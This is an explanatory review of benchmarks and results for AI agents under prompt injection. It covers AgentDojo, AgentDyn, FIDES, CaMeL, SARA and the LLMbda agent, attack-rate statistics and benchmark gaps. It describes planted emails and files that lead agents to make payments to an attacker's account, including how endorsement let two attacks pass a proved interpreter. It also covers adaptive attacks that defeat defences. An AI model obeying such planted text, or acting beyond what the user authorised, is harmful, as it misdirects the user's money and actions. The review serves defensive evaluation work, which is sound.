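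| Agenra | Source labels and complete records of what each value came from | The application's interpretation of the request | Only declared effects; the named lookup returns the right record | Python code that translates policies and runs calls | The reviewer's judgement |
| LeanGuard | The adapter's report of the outside systems | Policies that people have reviewed | Accurate descriptions of each tool's effects | The host, which must send every call to the monitor | The step that turns a conversation into a record of consent |
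| PACE | The recorded origins and paths | Permissions drawn from the authenticated request | Complete descriptions of effects | Adapters that must actually block the chosen paths | A channel that the tool's author cannot write to |
| CommitGate | Claims from the services that hold the current facts | A policy that names every relevant fact | A payment service that checks and pays in one indivisible step | The adapters and the monitor | An approval service that issues honest, unique approvals |

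## Measuring violations in running agents

The proofs depend on labels, policies and adapters that could be wrong, so researchers also run whole agents on data that contains hostile text and count how often the attacker succeeds.

### A task, a planted instruction and a check

A test case has three parts: a user task, an injection task and a check. The user task is an ordinary request, such as Dana's. The injection task is an attacker's goal, such as a payment to account X. The tester plants instructions for it somewhere an outsider could write. The check is code that inspects the simulated environment after the run, for example by looking for a transfer to X in the simulated bank. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the check detects the result the attacker wanted.

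*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments for office work, messaging, travel and banking, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases, including 144 in banking from 16 tasks and 9 goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to more than 900 pairings. Debenedetti and colleagues check the results with ordinary code because a language model acting as judge might also follow the planted text.

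AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside two measures of usefulness: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, and the share completed under attack with no harmful side effects. All three are necessary because an agent that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero. In the first experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

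*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme but uses harder tasks. It counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring an agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can score well on AgentDojo by sticking to its first plan. (About 20 are data-dependent under the classification used for FIDES.) AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, and the tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before checking out, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

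Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. This makes the runs easier to score but removes a safeguard that many real systems rely on.

### Results for agents with enforced checks

The table covers FIDES, which tracks labels; CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance; SARA, which reviews individual calls; and the LLMbda agent. The CaMeL rows come from reruns by Garby and colleagues, who left out runs that did not finish. The last column shows the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack.

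| System and model | Attacked runs | Attack type | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES without policy checks, GPT-4o | All AgentDojo pairings, averaged over 5 repetitions | One fixed template | 21 | 50–65%, by environment |
| FIDES with policy checks, GPT-4o | Same | Same | 0 | 41–59%, by environment |
| CaMeL without policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 240, banking | AgentDojo's 9 banking goals | 1 | 66.7% |
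| CaMeL without policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 382, banking | Same | 4 | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 231, banking | Same | 0 | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 357, banking | Same | 0 | 37.5% |
| LLMbda agent, GPT-5.2 | 432, banking | Same | 2 | 75.0% |
| LLMbda agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 432, banking | Same | 0 | 75.0% |
| LLMbda agent, MiMo-v2.5 | 432, banking | Same | 0 | 64.6% |
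| SARA, GPT-4o-mini | 3,528, AgentDojo | Four fixed templates | 0.06% (about 2) | 66.7% |
| SARA, GPT-4o-mini | 5,202, AgentDyn | Same | 0.17% (about 9) | 56.0% |
| SARA, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 3,528, AgentDojo | Same | 0.62% (about 22) | 81.2% |
| SARA, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 5,202, AgentDyn | Same | 0.63% (about 33) | 67.1% |

Comparisons are safest within one research team's experiments. With CaMeL's policy checks switched on, successful attacks fell from 5 in 622 runs to none in 588, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The size of that drop is uncertain because the banking environment has only 16 user tasks, and the 95% interval around 37.5% extends about 27 percentage points in each direction. The LLMbda agent completed more tasks with its label checks on, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse untrusted data, so its rules were looser.

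*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also compares SARA with CaMeL and with an undefended agent, against which 16% to 33% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL let through fewer attacks than SARA in three of the four settings, with rates between 0.11% and 0.28%. But its task completion rate was 16 to 40 percentage points below the undefended agent's, while SARA's was 6 to 12 points below. SARA's maximum attack success rate of 0.63% applies only to the two main models. With the small model Llama3.1-8B, 1.64% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 1.75% on AgentDyn.

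In the same experiments, the researchers stopped SARA from rejecting calls for unsupported arguments. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 2.49%, while task completion rose only from 66.7% to 69.2%. This supports checking Northwind's account separately from the decision to pay.

Comparisons between teams are much weaker because their models and policies differ. FIDES ran on GPT-4o, the LLMbda agent on newer models, and SARA on two small ones. FIDES's payment policy did not check the account, so its result of zero does not show that it would stop an email from redirecting a payment that Dana had ordered.

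The same system can get very different scores. Li and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks and let through no attacks with any of four models. In SARA's experiments, CaMeL completed 25% of AgentDyn's tasks with one model and 49% with the other. The two teams used different models, and SARA's version of the benchmark had 141 tasks, compared with 60 in the original. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each environment. CaMeL's scores therefore depend partly on how well those policies are written.

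Comparisons are also skewed by how studies treat human approval. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies scored defended agents as if no human were available, but undefended agents as if a human would approve every call. They applied the same rule to all the agents: a consequential call must either satisfy the policy or get a person's approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, FIDES 50.1% and their own Prudentia 59.1%. Enforcement made the agents more useful under this rule because the ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential call.

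### How two attacks passed a proved system

Both of the LLMbda agent's failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same pairing of task and attack, in which the attack replaces a file of payment instructions. The user's request requires sending untrusted text to a payment tool that accepts only trusted arguments, so the model's plan endorsed the file in advance. When the plan ran, the interpreter relabelled the attacker's text as trusted and the payment passed the check. The interpreter worked as proved, but neither theorem protects a payment's destination once a program uses endorsement.

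Garby and colleagues confirmed that removing endorsement blocks this attack, but removing it also makes some legitimate tasks impossible. Without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 of 48 attempts at user tasks instead of 36, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 instead of 31. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation involved a similar payment task, and CaMeL's developers considered that attack outside their threat model.

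Whether the two payments broke the rule depends on the definition. AgentDojo counts them as successful attacks because the money reached the attacker. Under Instruction Integrity, they might count as authorised because the user had delegated the decision to the file. A stricter specification would define whose file the user meant and who was allowed to change it, so the attacker's version would have no authority.

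### The statistics of rare successes

Two successes in 1,296 runs is a rate of 0.15%. Let *p* be the true rate, and suppose for now that the runs are independent. If *p* were 0.56%, the expected number of successes would be about 7.2, and the chance of getting two or fewer would be 2.5%. If *p* were just under 0.02%, the expected number would be about 0.24, and the chance of getting two or more would also be 2.5%. The 95% interval for *p* therefore runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.56%.

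If no attack succeeds in *n* runs, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. CaMeL's zero in 588 runs with policy checks thus has an upper bound of about 0.5%. These results cannot show that CaMeL's true rate is lower than the LLMbda agent's. If Dana's firm wanted evidence that fewer than one hostile email in 10,000 leads to a wrong payment, it would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

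However, the interval of 0.02% to 0.56% is too narrow because the LLMbda runs are not independent. They repeat 144 pairings, three times with each of three models, and repetitions of one pairing tend to give the same result. One of the 144 pairings failed at least once, so the failure rate per pairing is 0.7%, with an interval of about 0.02% to 3.8%.

In 97 of the pairings, the attack was also easy to stop, because it needed tool calls or file reads that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning in advance was generally enough. The label checks mattered mainly in the other 47. Garby and colleagues calculate that a perfect score on those 47 would show only that the agent resists at least 92.4% of such attacks.

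No interval of this kind limits what a determined attacker can achieve. Let *p*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a*. A benchmark with attacks *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ estimates their average,

(*p*(*a*₁) + … + *p*(*a*ₘ)) / *m*,

whereas an attacker will look for the attack with the highest *p*(*a*), which may not be in the benchmark at all. The LLMbda agent's average was 0.15%, but with GPT-5.2 the pairing that failed did so in two of its three runs. A criminal who knew that a firm gave its agent such requests would use that attack every time. More runs of the same cases would narrow the interval around the average without showing how bad the worst attack is.

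Debenedetti and colleagues partly account for this in AgentDojo by offering a stricter score that counts a case as lost if any attack in a given collection succeeds. The result still depends on how good the collection is.

### Current models without enforcement

Model developers also measure how well their models resist planted instructions without an external monitor. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. A firm can use this result to compare the model with others, but not to learn how often an attack would succeed.

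According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the older Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A figure for a model's resistance is therefore hard to interpret without the setting and the number of attempts.

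Attack success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. For the still older Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would give 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, after ten and over 99% after 100. The lower observed rates suggest that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. For Dana's firm, whether paying an invoice is one of the easily attacked scenarios matters more than the average rate.

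The method of counting can also change the result. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents had succeeded, on average across the models tested. A simpler automatic check gave 15.4%.

Government institutes take part in larger tests with human attackers. Gray Swan built its recurring competition with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several developers, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The scenarios include unintended financial transactions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an earlier round with 13 models. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They would naturally submit the attempts that seemed to have worked, so the success rate per submission would be higher than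 the rate per attempt.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

In an adaptive test, the attackers study the defence and change their approach until an attack works or they run out of attempts. Defences that depend on a model noticing or ignoring hostile text have done badly in such tests. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks on a combination of two such defences succeeded every time. The attacks in that study got past 12 other defences with similar ease.

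*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that even the most robust of the newer models it tested was vulnerable to the strongest automated attackers. It tested four versions of Gemini, with their external protections switched off, and several leading open-weight models. Researchers seldom release such strong automated attackers because criminals could misuse them, and the only openly reproducible one had very little success even against the previous generation of models. A firm that tests only with public attacks may therefore get a reassuring result even if its agent is vulnerable to a skilled attacker.

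AgentDyn has this weakness too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, which have probably seen the common templates in training. SARA's figures also come from fixed templates, and a model makes many of SARA's judgements, so 0.63% may not hold against an attacker who has studied how SARA works.

If a monitor enforces a fixed rule using a correct supplier record, no wording in an email can make it accept account X. An attacker would instead target whatever the rule leaves open, such as the invoice total or a file that the plan endorses. A useful adaptive test of such a monitor therefore targets its labels, policies and exceptions as well as the model.

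### What attack success rates miss

Most of these tests check whether an attack had an effect, whereas the rule concerns whether the action was authorised. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* criticises current benchmarks for not specifying which sources are authenticated, what they have authorised and where information may flow. AgentDojo treats whoever types the user task as "the user". If the intern asks for a payment and the agent makes it, the benchmark records a completed task even though the payment breaks the rule.

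Benchmarks also usually clear the agent's memory between tasks, according to the framework. If the agent saves a false payment limit from an email on Monday, that limit is erased before Dana orders the payment on Tuesday. An agent could therefore get a perfect score even if it saves every false claim it reads.

A third gap is that unauthorised calls can go uncounted when they do no visible harm. If Dana asks for a summary of the inbox and the agent pays Northwind because of a genuine reminder, the agent has broken the rule, but the check doesn't detect this because no attacker has gained anything. SARA's scoring similarly excludes unauthorised reads that have no outside effect, so an agent could look up salary records because an email suggested it and still count as secure.

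FIDES's results show how this affects a published score. With the policies on, AgentDojo's own checks found three successful attacks, all in the messaging environment. FIDES's developers examined such cases by hand and reduced the count to zero. One of their reasons for excluding a case was that the agent's policy allowed the action, such as sending a message without a link. That is a reasonable way to test whether the policy works, but the rule still forbids the message if an outsider's text caused it and the user never asked for it.

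Harmless planted instructions can test whether a model distinguishes a user's instructions from an outsider's, separately from whether it recognises dangerous actions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* argues that a model may accept a planted instruction as legitimate but refuse to carry it out because it recognises the action as dangerous. In a test with only harmful goals, such a model appears to make the distinction, but a planted request to add a harmless calendar entry would show that it can't.

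### A test that scores the rule itself

A test of the rule would begin with a written statement of authority for each case. Under the statement for Dana's office, Dana could order payments of up to 5,000 euros and the intern could order none. The account would have to come from the supplier record and the amount from the current invoice.

The test would then log every call that a tool executes, together with the tool's actual effects, and compare the log with the one-to-one correspondence formula. Five cases show how the results would differ from those of an ordinary benchmark:

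| Case | Result the rule requires | How an ordinary benchmark would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana orders the payment | At most one payment, of 1,240 euros to N | Scores it correctly |
| The intern types the same order | No payment | Counts a payment as a completed task |
| Dana asks for a summary, and Northwind's reminder is in the inbox | No payment | Has no attacker's goal to look for |
| An email plants a false limit on Monday, and Dana orders 20,000 euros on Tuesday | No payment | Clears the memory before Tuesday |
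| Dana orders payment of two invoices for the same amount | At most one payment for each | Scores it correctly if the check counts the payments |

The first two cases contain the same words and differ only in who typed them. A monitor that judges requests only by their wording must treat both the same, so it will either block Dana's request or allow the intern's. Other pairs could vary the date the firm withdrew Dana's rights, or whether an earlier payment had already used up the order.

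The score should include both the share of runs with at least one violation and the share of authorised tasks that the agent completed, because an agent that does nothing would score 0% on both. Testers who know how the monitor works should then get a fixed number of attempts at each case, say 100, and the report should give the share of cases in which at least one attempt caused a violation. Confidence intervals should treat each case as one unit, however many times the testers repeat it.

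The hardest part is deciding in advance which calls each request authorises. *AutoDojo* classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified, while 30 leave an argument open and 12 leave the action itself open. For the 42 underspecified tasks, several people could independently mark the authorised calls before any agent runs. They might disagree, for example, over whether "pay the invoice" authorises a payment to the bank account printed on it. The test should report such cases separately instead of scoring the agent against one person's reading.
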